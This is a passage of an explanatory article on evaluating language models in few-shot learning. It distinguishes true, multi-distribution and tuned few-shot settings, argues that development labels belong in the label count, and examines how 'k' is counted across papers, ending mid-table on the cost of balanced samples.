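# True few-shot learning: evaluating language models with at most k labelled examples per class and no development set

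## Few-shot learning with an off-the-shelf language model

Few-shot learning means learning a task from a handful of labelled examples, where ordinary machine learning would take thousands. For text, it now usually starts from a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of writing to predict what comes next. An off-the-shelf language model is one that people use as released and that its makers did not train or tune for the task. The approach matters because labels are expensive. A competent person has to read each example, and each new task needs a new set.

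Suppose a company wants to sort customer messages into three classes (billing, technical faults and cancellations), and its staff have labelled 16 messages of each class. The number of labelled examples is called k. Here k is counted per class, so k = 16 and the company has 16 × 3 = 48 labelled examples. Real projects look much like this. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, sorted patients' messages into four classes, from self-care to emergency, and drew their prompt examples from a pool of 40.

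### From a prompt to a label

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It can therefore classify a message if it is given a prompt, a text whose natural next word is the answer. For the customer messages, the prompt might open with an instruction: "Which topic is this message about? Answer billing, fault or cancellation." The instruction is followed by demonstrations, which are labelled examples for the model to imitate. Each shows a message and, on the next line, the word "Topic" with the right answer. The new message comes last in the same layout, but its final line stops after "Topic" for the model to complete. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call this contextual generation.

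The label words are the words that stand for the classes, and the template is the fixed wording around the messages. In-context learning means doing a task from instructions and demonstrations in the prompt, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

The practice became common with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) tested it on more than two dozen data sets, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations, the number that fit in its context window of 2,048 tokens. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations and 71.2% with many. The window is no longer much of a constraint. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 takes 128,000 tokens, so all 48 customer messages would fit easily.

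Somebody still has to turn the continuation into a class. One way is to let the model write and match its words to a class afterwards, which occasionally fails: for one model in Zhou and Li's tests, 2.7% of outputs matched none of the four labels. The alternative is to skip the writing and compare the probabilities of the label words, as Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, did. For a prompt X and a label y made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the score is

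L(y | X) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

and the label with the highest score wins. To express the scores as probabilities, take the exponential of each and divide by the total. If billing scores −0.4, fault −1.5 and cancellation −2.3, the exponentials are 0.67, 0.22 and 0.10, and the answer is billing with a probability of about 67%.

Long labels are at a disadvantage because every extra token adds another negative term to the sum. "Cancellation" can lose to "fault" merely because the model's vocabulary splits it into more pieces. Dividing by the total, which Dikaios and colleagues offer as a remedy, doesn't help, since it divides every score by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged. Brown and colleagues mostly compared the likelihood per token instead. On three data sets they switched to a different correction because it scored better on held-out labelled examples, so even the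 rule for choosing an answer can depend on labelled data.

### The same examples as training data

The company could instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the 48 messages to change its weights. The training program measures how wrong the model's answer is on an example, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over the whole set, often several times. Afterwards the prompt does not need any demonstrations.

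Whether in-context learning or fine-tuning works better depends on the number of examples. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, compared them on 23 difficult tasks with Google's open Gemma 2 models. With 30 examples, the version with 9 billion weights averaged 57.1% by in-context learning and 52.8% by fine-tuning. With about 150 examples, in-context learning stayed about the same (56.6%), while fine-tuning rose to 69.7%. They found that fine-tuning often overtakes in-context learning somewhere between 10 and 100 examples, a range that includes the company's 48. The comparison slightly favours in-context learning, because they reported its best result among several numbers of demonstrations. Their own proposal, fine-tuning on prompts that contain demonstrations, reached 68.7% with 30 examples.

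The fine-tuning method matters at least as much. Standard fine-tuning adds an output layer with random starting weights, and 48 examples are very few to train it with. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, instead kept the template and label words and trained the model to fill the gap, which adds no new weights. One of their tasks was to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With 16 examples for each of the three classes, they had 48 in total, the same number as the company. Standard fine-tuning of RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, reached 48.4% accuracy, and fine-tuning with a prompt reached 77.2%.

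A language model can learn a task from a few labelled examples because most of its learning happened in pretraining. Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, gave the same ten labelled examples to language models and to simple classifiers that start with no knowledge of the task. On news topics, every method scored 88% or 89%. On the sentiment of film reviews, a vote among the ten examples scored 72% and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 92%, a difference that presumably comes from pretraining. The ten examples were the closest matches to each test item from a full training set, so these are not strictly few-shot scores, but the comparison is fair because every method had the same ten.

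### What somebody has to choose

Few-shot learning with a language model requires many decisions before the model can be run. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) reports that few-shot scores are very sensitive to the prompt, the order of the examples, the decoding strategy (the rule that turns the model's probabilities into an output), other settings, and the learning algorithm. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives much the same list and adds the wording of the answers and the selection of demonstrations.

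Small changes to a prompt's wording can greatly reduce accuracy. In Gao and colleagues' three-class task, the best template put the blank for the label word between the two sentences. Moving the blank to the end cut accuracy from 77.2% to 65.8%, with the same examples and label words. On film reviews, the label words "great" and "terrible" gave 92.7%, and swapping them gave 83.2%. Using "cat" for positive and "dog" for negative still gave 91.5%, so after fine-tuning a meaningless label did less harm than a misleading one. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites an earlier result in which formatting alone changed scores by up to 76 points on a set of language tasks.

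More demonstrations can make the instruction matter less. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) tests Qwen3-235B, a large open model, on addition problems written with a multiplication sign instead of a plus sign. As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 50, the model worked out the real task and became less sensitive to the wrong sign. When the wrong sign varied at random, the model became more sensitive to it. It is unclear how far these arithmetic results carry over to sorting messages.

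The label of a demonstration can also skew a model's predictions. Dikaios and colleagues gave Llama 3.2, with 3 billion weights, a single demonstration in a balanced three-class task and compared the mix of its predictions with the true mix. They used total variation distance, which is zero for a perfect match and would be 0.67 if every prediction fell into one class. The distance rose from 0.26 with no demonstration to 0.61 with one labelled "neutral", so nearly all the predictions fell into one class. Gemma 2 shifted much less in the same test, from 0.01 to 0.12, and the label had no significant effect on the scores of Mistral 7B.

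The order of the demonstrations affects accuracy nearly as much as the choice of demonstrations. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) put each of ten sets of demonstrations into ten different orders and measured accuracy on 500 test items. The standard deviation in accuracy averaged 2.3 points between sets and 2.0 points between orders of the same set. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of ten orders will typically differ by about six points. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, the newest model they tried, was more sensitive to order than to selection. They were able to find good orders, but they used 1,000 further labelled examples to do so. About 250 would have been enough, which is still five times what the company has.

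The best number of demonstrations differs from model to model. In Zhou and Li's study, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.374 with no demonstrations, 0.422 with 4 and 0.475 with 12, averaged over the classes. Llama 3.1 got worse with 4 and much better with 12, while Qwen3-8B peaked at 4. Dikaios and colleagues found that the predictions of Microsoft's Phi-4-Mini collapsed in the three-class task with up to five demonstrations, but that with fifteen it matched the best model in the study.

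Fine-tuning also requires choosing a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, and deciding when to stop. Bornschein and colleagues tried three learning rates and five numbers of passes over the data, fifteen combinations in all. The choice of model often matters most. In the three-class task of Dikaios and colleagues, the best accuracy was 50% for Llama 3.2 and 81% for Gemma 2.

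Most of these measurements come from small models. Li and colleagues found that larger models were steadier within several of the open families they tested, so the strongest current models may well be less fragile. However, the results for GPT-5 Nano are a reason not to assume this.

### Training, development and test sets

Good practice splits labelled data into three sets. The method learns from the training set, either through demonstrations in a prompt or through fine-tuning. Researchers use the development set, often called a validation set, to compare candidate prompts and settings. They use the test set only after every choice is final, to compute the score.

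The examples used to choose a prompt should be kept apart from the test set because a prompt can score well by luck. Suppose twenty prompts each have a true accuracy of 80%, and we try them all on the same 32 messages. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 92% on average. Real prompts tend to fail on the same messages, which makes this effect smaller but doesn't remove it. On a test set that nobody used for choosing, the winner would score about 80%.

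In practice, it is easy to end up using the test set as a development set. Zhou and Li kept their demonstrations separate from the 300 messages on which they scored the models. But they compared 0, 4 and 12 demonstrations on those same messages, and their main table gives each model's result at its best setting. With only three options, this probably inflates the scores only slightly, and they report all three results so readers can check.

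A development set also requires labelled examples. Gao and colleagues limited theirs to the size of the training set, reasoning that a larger one would defeat the purpose of learning from limited data. Under that rule, the company would need another 48 labelled messages for development, or would have to split the 48 it has between training and development.

### How precisely a test set measures accuracy

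A score on a finite test set is an estimate. If a classifier is right with probability p on each message, and the n test messages are independent, one answer has variance p(1−p), and the average of n answers has variance p(1−p)/n. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true one, is the square root:

SE = √(p(1−p)/n)

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting it beside every score, and gives the 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a measured accuracy of 80% the numbers are these:

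| Test messages | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7.1 points | 66% to 94% |
| 48 | 5.8 points | 69% to 91% |
| 300 | 2.3 points | 75% to 85% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 78% to 82% |

Comparing two prompts is harder than scoring one. By Miller's formulas, if two prompts each score around 80% on the same 32 messages and their results correlate at 0.5, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points. A prompt that is truly five points better would look worse about a quarter of the time.

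Even these intervals are usually far too narrow when the test set is small, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. For example, the formula gives a standard error of zero for a model that gets all 32 messages right, even though 32 messages are too few to show that it never makes mistakes. The test items may also not be independent. Fifty complaints about one outage are closer to one observation than to fifty, and on a reading test whose questions share passages, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by assuming independence.

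NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication of the US standards institute, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The company needs the second kind because it cares about next month's messages, and the simple formula suits that purpose. But the formula covers only the variation from the choice of test messages. Another random draw of the 48 labelled examples would also give a different score, and another order or template might too. Gao and colleagues therefore averaged over five draws, and in their three-class task the results still had a standard deviation of 3.7 points.

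The company reports 80% from 48 labelled examples. It may have chosen its prompt using only those 48, by testing prompts on several hundred more labelled messages, or by tuning on other labelled tasks, and the reported figure doesn't show which. Few-shot evaluation therefore needs a rule about which data a score may depend on.

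## Three settings that share the name "few-shot"

In 2021, Perez and colleagues gave separate names to three settings that researchers had been calling "few-shot learning". The settings differ in the labelled data a developer may use to choose a method. In tuned few-shot learning, the model learns from a few examples, but the developer chooses the prompt and hyperparameters on a large development set from the same task. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the developer makes those choices with labelled data from other tasks. In true few-shot learning, the developer has only the few examples and must make every choice from them.

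The company that sorts customer messages could use the same 48 labelled examples in any of these settings and report the result as "16-shot accuracy". If its staff label 300 more messages and keep whichever prompt scores best on them, this is tuned few-shot learning. If they copy a template and a number of demonstrations that worked on a bank's labelled messages, this is multi-distribution few-shot learning. If they use nothing beyond the 48 messages, this is true few-shot learning.

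### What a developer tries to minimise

The definitions rest on a formula for how badly a method does on average, its expected loss:

EL(A, R) = E_{D_train, D_val} [ L( A(D_train, R); D_val ) ]

A is the learning algorithm, which here includes everything the developer decides, such as the model, the prompt and the learning rate. D_train is the set of labelled examples it learns from. R stands for random factors that affect the result, such as the order of the examples or the starting weights of a new output layer. A(D_train, R) is the resulting classifier, which takes in a message and returns a label. D_val is a set of labelled examples that the classifier has not seen.

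L is the loss, a number that grows as the predictions on D_val get worse. Perez and colleagues compared prompts by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. In the earlier example, the model gave billing 67% and cancellation 10%, so its loss is about 0.4 if the message was about billing and about 2.3 if it was about cancelling.

E is the average over all possible training and validation sets drawn from the task's distribution, D. For the company, D is the whole stream of customer messages with their correct labels. The formula averages over the data and keeps R fixed, but Perez and colleagues also averaged over R when they compared prompts, because the order of demonstrations matters so much. The developer wants the A with the smallest EL.

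Averaging over D_train helps keep one lucky set of examples from making a method look good. *Language Model Representations for Efficient Few-Shot Tabular Classification* (2026) estimates such an average for tabular data, using 128 random pairings of examples and query at each number of examples from 2 to 512. It rejects an earlier baseline whose developers had searched for the best set of examples for each task and reused it for every query, since someone with few labels couldn't do that search.

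Nobody can compute EL exactly, since that would take the whole distribution. With plenty of data, one large training set and one large validation set give a good estimate. In the multi-distribution setting, developers average over many small pairs of sets from different tasks and hope that the new task resembles them. In the tuned setting, they have a small D_train and a large D_val from the task itself. In the true setting, they must approximate EL from D_train alone, for example by hiding some of the examples and predicting them from the rest. When Perez and colleagues tried this, it worked only slightly better than picking a prompt at random.

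### Which setting published results belong to

Under Perez and colleagues' classification, GPT-3's results are tuned. Where a task had separate development and test sets, GPT-3's developers tried a few numbers of demonstrations on the development set and used the best one on the test set. They also tried several phrasings of the prompt for WiC, a task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but none worked well. The number of shots they reported counts only the demonstrations in the prompt, not the labels that helped them pick that number.

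*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) compares five models on 200 news items and finds that choosing the wrong number of demonstrations can lower F1 by up to 0.34. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms. The paper recommends measuring how each model's score changes with the number of demonstrations, which requires labelled data.

ADAPET is a more extreme case. Tam, Menon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training*, fine-tuned a model on 32 labelled examples for each task in SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks. It averaged 76.0 on the hidden test set, against 71.8 for GPT-3. They wanted to avoid the roughly 9,000 unlabelled examples per task that an earlier method, PET, had needed. But they used the full labelled development set to choose how many words to mask in training and which saved version of the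 model to keep. For RTE, one of the eight tasks, that set has 277 examples by Gao and colleagues' count, nearly nine times as many as the training set.

Tam and colleagues justified this by saying PET's developers had presumably used the full development set for the settings that ADAPET copied. By contrast, Gao and colleagues liken PET's approach to "shooting in the dark", saying that its developers used no development set and picked settings on practical grounds. Perez and colleagues doubt that anyone designed such sophisticated methods without looking at validation scores, though an outsider can't settle this. Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, later answered part of the doubt by showing that PET, their own method, performs strongly without a development set if it is configured correctly.

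The same method can belong to different settings depending on how people run it. For a comparison without development data, *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (2022) trained ADAPET for the usual 1,000 batches but used the final model instead of selecting the best checkpoint, as ADAPET normally does.

Gao and colleagues' method, LM-BFF, is harder to classify. They did most of their development on two of their fifteen tasks (film-review sentiment and three-class entailment), and used pilot runs on those two to choose the range of learning rates and batch sizes to search. They called their setting "close to a true few-shot setting", at least for the other tasks. Perez and colleagues call it multi-distribution because labelled data from other tasks shaped the method. In their terms, I'd describe the scores on the other thirteen tasks as multi-distribution with a small development set,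 and those on the two pilot tasks as closer to tuned.

Work on images has the same problem. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) finds that recent few-shot methods for models that link images and text tune important settings for each data set on a large part of the test set. Even "zero-shot" results can depend on labels. Perez and colleagues noticed from the published code of CLIP, one such model, that its developers had tuned prompts and class names on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images. The developers attributed a five-point gain to prompt tuning alone.

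Much of the tuning is now automatic. A prompt optimiser is a program that proposes new prompts, scores them on labelled examples and keeps the best. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) describes runs in which the optimiser scores all 300 validation examples 20 or 30 times, which makes 6,000 to 9,000 scored answers. In the experiments of *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), two optimisers used 400 and 500 validation examples, and a third used 972 training and 900 validation examples. The final prompt may contain five demonstrations, so a reader who sees only the prompt would count five labels even though the optimiser used hundreds.

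### Why development examples belong in the count

Perez and colleagues argue that tuned few-shot learning is not few-shot learning, starting from the premise that people want few-shot learning because labels are expensive. People who like prompts for another reason, such as not needing a training run, can consistently accept a tuned score, but they can't claim that it took only k labelled examples per class.

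Kann, Cho and Bowman had made a similar complaint two years earlier about research on languages with little data. *Towards Realistic Practices In Low-Resource Natural Language Processing* (2019) listed experiments in which the development set was larger than the training set, including one with 100 training examples and 1,000 development examples. Researchers had often shrunk the training set to imitate a shortage of data but kept the rest of the set-up unchanged.

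The next step is that choosing a prompt or setting on labelled examples uses the information in those labels. Gao and colleagues accepted this, which is why they allowed a development set only as large as the training set. They also measured what a larger one adds. In one condition they used no development set and took their settings from PET's developers. In the others they chose settings on a development set of equal size, or on one ten times larger. These are the results for fine-tuning with a prompt, in per cent (accuracy, except that the paraphrase task uses F1):

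| Task | Training examples | No development set | Equal size | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 32 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Entailment, three classes | 48 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.7 |
| Question type, six classes | 96 | 84.8 | 84.8 | 89.3 |
| Paraphrase | 32 | 70.2 | 74.5 | 80.9 |

Going from the equal set to the larger one added 0.3 to 6.4 points. Standard fine-tuning also gained 0.6 to 3.6 points. Gao and colleagues didn't report standard deviations here, and in their main results these were as high as 5 points for two of the tasks, so no single difference is very reliable. But the larger set gave better results in all eight comparisons.

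The equal-sized development set was less useful. It beat having no development set in five of the eight comparisons, tied in one and did worse in two. This is not surprising, because it was used to choose among 90 candidates, from three learning rates, three batch sizes and ten evaluation points per run. Accuracy on 32 examples can take only 33 different values, so many candidates must tie.

*Transfer Learning and Distant Supervision for Multilingual Transformer Models* (2020) makes a similar compromise for African languages, with ten development sentences for ten training sentences, and reports only a small effect on performance.

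*LAMP* (2026) describes a 4-shot method for image classification. In tests on satellite photos, its researchers chose the method's settings using one, four or 540 validation images per class. With one validation image per class, the search fell back on the baseline 19 times out of 20, so the method added almost nothing. With four, it gained 3.3 points over the baseline on one of the two models tested, and with 540 it gained 5.3. All of these are "4-shot" results, but the last one depends on 544 labelled images per class.

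More validation data does not always help. For microscope image segmentation, *ε-Seg++* (2026) reports that with 20,000 training annotations, choosing the model on 5,000 validation annotations gave a better result than choosing it on all 98,000 (0.830 against 0.817 on an overlap score where 1 is perfect). With the smallest training sets, choosing on the full validation pool did give the best model. The choice of validation set also mattered less as the training set grew, so development labels seem to matter most when training labels are scarce, as in few-shot learning.

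Picking one of 90 candidates takes at most log₂ 90, or about 6.5 bits, of information from the labels, however large the development set is, while the labels of 48 examples in three equal classes contain up to 76 bits. Prompt optimisers aren't bound by this selection limit, because they can read the examples that a prompt got wrong and write new instructions in response. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) follows 17 optimised prompts and finds an average gain of 7.9 points on the validation examples and 5.2 points on test examples. The 5.2 points are a real improvement from using the labels. The remaining 2.7 probably come from fitting the particular validation examples, which is why those examples can't double as a test set.

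The argument also assumes that anyone who has development examples could train on them instead. *Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested this in weak supervision, where a model trains on easily obtained but error-prone labels from sources such as keyword rules. Researchers had reported large gains from these methods, but they had chosen settings on correctly labelled validation sets, often with thousands of examples. Without any correct labels, none of the methods did better than the rules themselves. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the validation sets, it beat the specialised methods in almost all cases across eight data sets.

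They then reduced the number of correct labels. With more than about ten per class, training on them was still better on most data sets. With fewer than five per class, COSINE, one of the best specialised methods, did better by using them only to choose settings. COSINE also had between about 1,700 and 115,000 noisy examples to learn from, which the plain model did not. If both had started from the same data, training on the correct labels would probably have needed fewer of them to beat COSINE.

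The claim is weaker for in-context learning, because Bornschein and colleagues found that extra examples help it far less than they help fine-tuning. If the company can only use a model through a provider that doesn't offer fine-tuning, choosing a prompt may well be the best use of 300 extra labels, but the company has still paid for them.

So Perez and colleagues conclude that development examples count as labelled examples, and that the fair comparison for a tuned method is an ordinary supervised learner trained on all |D_train| + |D_val| examples. Counted this way, Gao and colleagues' 16-shot results use 32 labels per class, or 176 with the larger development set. If the company tunes its prompt on 300 extra messages, it should compare the result with a model fine-tuned on all 348.

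### Objections

Developers may tune a hyperparameter once and reuse it on many tasks. If a developer uses 1,000 labels to find a good learning rate and then applies it to 100 tasks, the tuning averages ten labels per task. This is a good reason to treat multi-distribution learning as a legitimate setting of its own. This reasoning doesn't apply to a method that developers tuned and tested on the same benchmark, since no new task benefits from the tuning.

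Kann and colleagues tested whether settings carry over between languages by choosing the number of training passes from other languages instead of from a development set in the target language. On average the difference was small. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points for word inflection and 0.7 for modernising old spelling, and rose by 0.5 for transliterating names. The loss could be much larger for individual languages. For inflection in Azeri, accuracy was 64% with the development set and 46% with the number chosen from other languages.

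Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, found something similar for image models. They drew ten one-shot tasks from a single set of satellite photos, and the best learning rate for the main part of the model varied 25-fold between them. How much the choice of settings affects accuracy depends on the data. Nine settings gave average accuracies from 42% to 71% on the satellite photos, while the same kind of search gave 60% to 62% on photos of aircraft. Using a borrowed setting often lowers accuracy only slightly, but without labels from the new task it is hard to tell when the loss will be larger.

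The label budget excludes data used only for a final check, because that check measures the system without changing it. This answers another objection, that the setting is unrealistic because anyone who deploys a system needs labelled data to check it. If the company checks its classifier on 300 messages, dislikes the result, rewrites the prompt and checks again, those messages have become a development set. And if it has 300 labelled messages to spare, it is no longer in a 16-shot setting and should consider training on some of them.

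A company with only 48 labels can still partly check its system by splitting the examples into a part to learn from and a part to test on, repeating this with different splits, and averaging the results. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) finds that 20 such splits are equivalent to a single test set 2.2 to 10.5 times larger. Its smallest real data set has 30 images, with six held out each time. If the same range applies there, the splits are equivalent to between 13 and 63 test images, and at 80% accuracy the standard error is between 5 and 11 points. That is precise enough to detect a serious failure, but not to choose between two decent prompts.

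The best objection, in my view, is that a tuned score answers a different and perfectly good question: how well can the model do?

In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) make this case for companies choosing between models. They optimised the prompt separately for each of five models on eight data sets, three public and five from the software company SAP. They compared the ranking of the models before and after with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. When they optimised only the instructions, tau averaged 0.23, so the ranking under default prompts only weakly predicted the ranking under optimised ones. On a set of school maths problems, a different model ranked first after optimisation.

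They ran each optimisation only once, so some of these changes in ranking may be due to chance. When they also optimised the demonstrations, they used up to 200 training and 300 validation examples. Their conclusion still seems right for a company that can label that many, but a company with 48 labels can't assume that it would get the same ranking.

Kann and colleagues similarly concede that a development set may be acceptable for comparing methods under equal conditions when absolute performance is not what matters. But using one can change how the methods rank. ADAPET fell below PET on average when Perez and colleagues took away its development set.

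A tuned score also depends on the search and the number of labels used, so it is a lower limit on what the model can do, not necessarily the best it can do. *FLARE* (2026) compares prompt optimisers on emotion classification with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. One optimiser raised the score from 37.5 to 52.7, another from 38.0 to 43.6, and a third from 36.7 to 38.0. The first two optimisers' improved scores are the best from several sizes of validation set.

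Each kind of score answers a question that somebody has, and each has its own fair comparison:

| Score | Question it answers | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|
| True few-shot | How well will this method work for someone with k labelled examples per class and no others? | Methods that make every choice from the same examples |
| Multi-distribution | How well will a method developed on other tasks work on a new task with k examples per class? | Methods developed on the same other tasks |
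| Tuned few-shot | How well does this model work after a search that used this many labels? | Any learner, including fine-tuning, with the same total number of labels |

Perez and colleagues point out that researchers have compared scores across these rows. Such comparisons give the method with access to more labelled data an advantage that k does not show.

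## What k counts

Two true few-shot scores with the same k may not be comparable, because researchers use k for at least four numbers: the labelled examples per class, the labelled examples in total, the demonstrations in one prompt, and the labelled examples available to choose from.

### Four numbers with one name

Gao and colleagues count per class, and multiply by the number of classes to get the total:

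K_tot = K × |Y|

K is the number of labelled training examples per class, so a task has K × |Y| of them in total, where |Y| is the number of classes. "Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners" uses K = 16, which gives 32 examples for its two-class tasks and 96 for its six-class task. One task asks for a number instead of a class, so its training examples are split at the median value and the two halves are treated as classes.

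Schick and Schütze (2020), in *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, counted the total number of examples per task. They drew 32 at random for each of the eight SuperGLUE tasks and published them as FewGLUE so that others could compare methods on the same examples. Alex, Lifland and colleagues (2021), in *RAFT*, also counted the total, providing 50 examples for each of eleven practical classification tasks. In their experience, people are willing to label at most about that many for a task with a few thousand unlabelled texts.

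The total number of labelled examples measures the labelling effort directly, but gives little information about how well they cover the classes. Banking77, one of the RAFT tasks, sorts bank customers' questions into 77 classes. Fifty examples leave at least 27 of these classes unseen, as Schick and Schütze pointed out in 2021. If all the classes were equally common, 50 random questions would miss about 40 of them on average. GPT-3 scored an average F1 of 0.30 across the classes, while non-experts with access to the same 50 examples scored 0.61.

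When k is counted per class, it is easy to underestimate the total labelling effort for a task with many classes. Banking77 has 77 classes, so five examples per class requires 385 labels, and sixteen per class requires 1,232.

Work on in-context learning often uses k for the number of demonstrations in one prompt. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) selects K demonstrations for a prompt from a pool of N labelled examples, so a score with K = 8 could depend on 8 labels or on 8,000. The number of demonstrations equals the number of labels if every query uses the same demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) does this, so each of its 32-shot prompts needs 32 labels.

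A prompt may include only some of the labelled examples, even when there are few of them. Gao and colleagues have 16 examples per class, but their method puts only one per class in each prompt. Alex and colleagues tested GPT-3 with 5, 10, 25 or all 50 of the available examples in the prompt.

| What k counts | Example | Stated k | Labelled examples available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per class | Gao and colleagues | 16 | 32 to 96, depending on the task |
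| Examples in total | Schick and Schütze, FewGLUE | 32 | 32 |
| Demonstrations in one prompt | *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* | K | N, which can be far larger |
| Examples available to choose from | Alex and colleagues, RAFT | 50 | 50, of which a prompt may show only 5 |

The value of k alone is ambiguous, even when two papers use the same tasks. A paper removes most of the ambiguity by giving the number of labelled examples per class, the number of classes and the number of examples in each prompt.

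### Exactly k, at least k, at most k

A count per class also needs a rule for classes with unequal numbers of examples. "Exactly k" works if every text has one label and every class is common. Otherwise, exactly k can be impractical or impossible, and "at most k" describes the data better.

A random sample may contain fewer than k examples of a rare class. One RAFT task is to decide which papers pass the first screening for a review of research on charitable giving. Schick and Schütze found that 49 of its 50 random examples had the same label, so the sample did not contain five of each class.

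The labelled examples may also not fit in the prompt. Schick and Schütze found that 32 examples from MultiRC, a reading task, would need more than 10,000 tokens, about five times GPT-3's window. Alex and colleagues shortened their examples. They reserved three-quarters of the available space for demonstrations and divided it equally, so five demonstrations could have about 300 tokens each, and fifty about 30. Long documents can fill even a current model's window, and providers usually charge by the token.

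One text can carry several labels. For example, a customer's complaint that an outage led to a wrong bill belongs to both "fault" and "billing", so adding it to the sample raises both counts.

Researchers have studied this problem most in named entity recognition, the task of finding the names in a text and giving each a type, such as person or place. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Few-NERD*. If a sample needs five names of each of five types and is one name short, the next sentence must contain one name of the type that is short and no other names. Such sentences are hard to find in text full of names. *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* (2023) points out that finding whole sentences with exactly K examples of every label is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

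Ding and colleagues allow between K and 2K names of each entity type. Their procedure builds a sample by picking sentences at random, adding each one unless it would take a type above 2K names or bring in a type that isn't among the chosen ones. It stops when every chosen type has at least K names. A "5-shot" sample with five types therefore contains 25 to 50 names.

Later papers differ in how strictly they apply k. *LLM-DA* (2024) describes exactly k examples per type as the standard and relaxes it to at most 1.25k. *Enhancing Low-resource Fine-grained Named Entity Recognition by Leveraging Coarse-grained Datasets* (2023) allows K to K + 5. *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* requires at least K and sets no upper limit. *Named Entity Recognition in COVID-19 tweets with Entity Knowledge Augmentation* (2025) also requires at least k of each specialist type,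 but guards against any type becoming too frequent. *Acquiring Bidirectionality via Large and Small Language Models* (2024) keeps the exact count by using only sentences that contain a single type.

| Rule | Names of each type in a "10-shot" sample |
|---|---|
| Exactly K, single-type sentences only | 10 |
| Up to 1.25K | at most 12 |
| K to K + 5 | 10 to 15 |
| K to 2K | 10 to 20 |
| At least K | 10 or more, with no upper limit |

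A method that has 20 names per type could easily beat one that has 10, although both would report a 10-shot score. The exact rule avoids this but changes the task, since real sentences often mix people, places and organisations. (*Acquiring Bidirectionality via Large and Small Language Models* also picks its three best settings by their scores on a separate validation set, so its K-shot results are tuned in any case.)

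The number of names also differs from the number of texts that someone had to label. *Enhancing Low-resource Fine-grained Named Entity Recognition by Leveraging Coarse-grained Datasets* covers 66 types, so its 10-shot sample has at least 660 names, but these come from only about 300 sentences. *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor* adds one sentence without labels for every sentence with them. Someone had to read those sentences too, so the number of annotated sentences is twice what the K-shot rule suggests.

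The same question arises when an item can have several labels. *Few-Shot Learning for Industrial Time Series* (2025), on monitoring screw-fastening machines, considers two answers. The first is to treat every combination of labels as its own class, which would give the company a fourth class, "billing and fault", with its own k. The second is to sample separately for each label. The same item can then be drawn twice, so a 5-shot sample may hold fewer than five different items per label.

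For true few-shot evaluation, "at most k" is more useful than "at least k", because only an upper limit can support the claim that a method works with no more than a given number of labels. An upper limit can also always be met by adding sentences one at a time, skipping any that would push a class above k, and stopping when no remaining sentence fits. Some classes will then have fewer than k examples, so a paper should report the actual counts next to the score.

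### The cost of a balanced sample

Researchers usually sample from data sets that already have labels, so they can balance the classes without any extra labelling. But the company starts with unlabelled messages, and its staff can't tell which ones are cancellations until they read them.

If a class makes up a share π of the messages, a random message belongs to it with probability π. On average, someone must label 1/π messages to find one example, and to find k examples they must label

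k / π

messages. Five examples of a class with a share of 1% therefore cost 500 labels on average. Luck matters a lot here: about one time in ten, it would take more than 800.

Real shares are often small. Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?*, list the class shares of ten data sets, three of which are about harmful tweets on COVID-19. These are the average costs of finding harmful tweets at the shares they give:

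| Class | Share | Labels to find 5 | Labels to find 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful tweets, Bulgarian training data | 13% | 38 | 123 |
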